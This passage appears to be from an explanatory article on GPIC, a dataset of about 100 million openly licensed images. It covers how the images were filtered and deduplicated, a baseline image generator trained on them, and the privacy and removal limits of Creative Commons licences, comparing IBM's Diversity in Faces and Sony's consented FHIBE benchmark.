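The dataset's builders started with 110,569,761 images, 87.7% from Flickr and the rest from Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. They accepted only four kinds of legal status: CC BY, which allows any use with credit to the creator; CC0, under which the creator gives up all rights as far as the law allows; public domain; and "no known restrictions", a label that museums and archives often use for old photographs.

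For each image, the dataset includes the name and web address of the licence, an attribution and the time of download. It leaves out the image's own address to avoid publishing another URL index. This makes the licences harder to check. If someone uploaded a stolen photograph to Flickr and marked it CC BY, a user of the dataset sees the false licence but has no direct link to the page where the mistake might be obvious.

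The filtering was light compared with that of web datasets. Programs removed about 0.01% of the pool for extreme sizes or shapes, 0.3% for poor quality and 0.35% as unsafe, roughly 730,000 images in total. Most of the other images removed were duplicates or under 256 pixels, and 101.3 million images remained.

Chandrasegaran and colleagues were reluctant to discard near-duplicates from GPIC because licensed images are costly to obtain. They used the same copy-recognition model as MONET's makers, who had treated a similarity above 0.75 as a match, but they removed the lower-resolution image of a pair only if its similarity exceeded 0.9625. They also looked for groups of at least five images linked by similarities above 0.90 and kept only the sharpest image from each. The stricter threshold helps keep different shots of the same scene, but it also leaves more near-copies in the dataset.

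The final release has 100 million training images, 200,000 validation images and 1 million test images, with captions generated by a vision-language model. At 12.9 terabytes, it was small enough for the team to host the images themselves, which avoids the problem of links in a URL index dying or changing.

To test the collection, they trained an image generator with 1.1 billion parameters on all the training images once, which took about 40 hours on eight high-end chips. They scored its output with a version of the Fréchet distance that uses DINOv2's features, where lower is better. The generator's best score was 76.25, compared with 7.44 for 50,000 real images. They meant this as a starting point for other researchers, not as the best possible result. They did not train the same generator on unlicensed web images, so the experiment doesn't show how much quality, if any, developers lose by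 using only licensed ones.

GPIC is also much smaller than the web datasets, with about one training image for every 58 image-text pairs in LAION-5B. Nearly all its growth would have to come from a few websites where people choose open licences. Those websites may have many pictures of birds and old buildings but few of ordinary products or the insides of poorer homes.

### What a licence leaves open

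An image's licence comes from the copyright holder, who is usually the photographer and often not one of the people pictured. One of GPIC's sample images shows a performer blowing a flame while others watch. The photographer could license the picture without asking anyone in the audience. Creative Commons licences explicitly exclude the privacy and publicity rights of the people pictured.

In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million face photographs that people had posted on Flickr under Creative Commons licences. IBM wanted to help developers make face recognition fairer, but it had not asked the people in the pictures for permission. Some photographers objected, although they had chosen licences that allow reuse. A person who agrees to let a blog reprint a holiday picture may never have considered that it could be used for face recognition.

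Captions can add to the privacy problem even when the image is licensed. Chandrasegaran and colleagues point out that writing new captions avoids copying personal information from the original text. But GPIC's captions, like other model-written captions, can repeat names legible in the picture. One sample caption gives the full name of a builder from an 18th-century plaque. Repeating that name is harmless, but repeating others could expose personal information.

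Removal also conflicts with GPIC's aim of staying the same so that researchers can compare results over the years. Someone who discovers their picture in the dataset may want it removed at once. The makers could publish a new version without the picture, as ImageNet's makers could, but existing users would still have the old files. A photographer who changes a Creative Commons licence cannot withdraw permission from people who already received the picture under the old one.

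Sony AI avoided more of these problems with the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in November 2025 to test whether computer vision programs treat different groups of people fairly. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Sony commissioned the photographs for the benchmark, paid the people in them and obtained their informed consent. They can later withdraw their consent and have their images removed.

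This works because Sony knows who the participants are and can connect each one to their pictures. LAION would have to identify a stranger from a web address and a caption. But commissioning pictures is slow and expensive. GPIC has nearly 10,000 times as many images as FHIBE, and even at an assumed $10 per image, commissioning that many would cost about $1 billion. FHIBE can be small because it is a test set, for which a few thousand carefully chosen images may be enough. Withdrawal is also harder to honour once other people have downloaded the files, because Sony has to rely on them to delete their copies.
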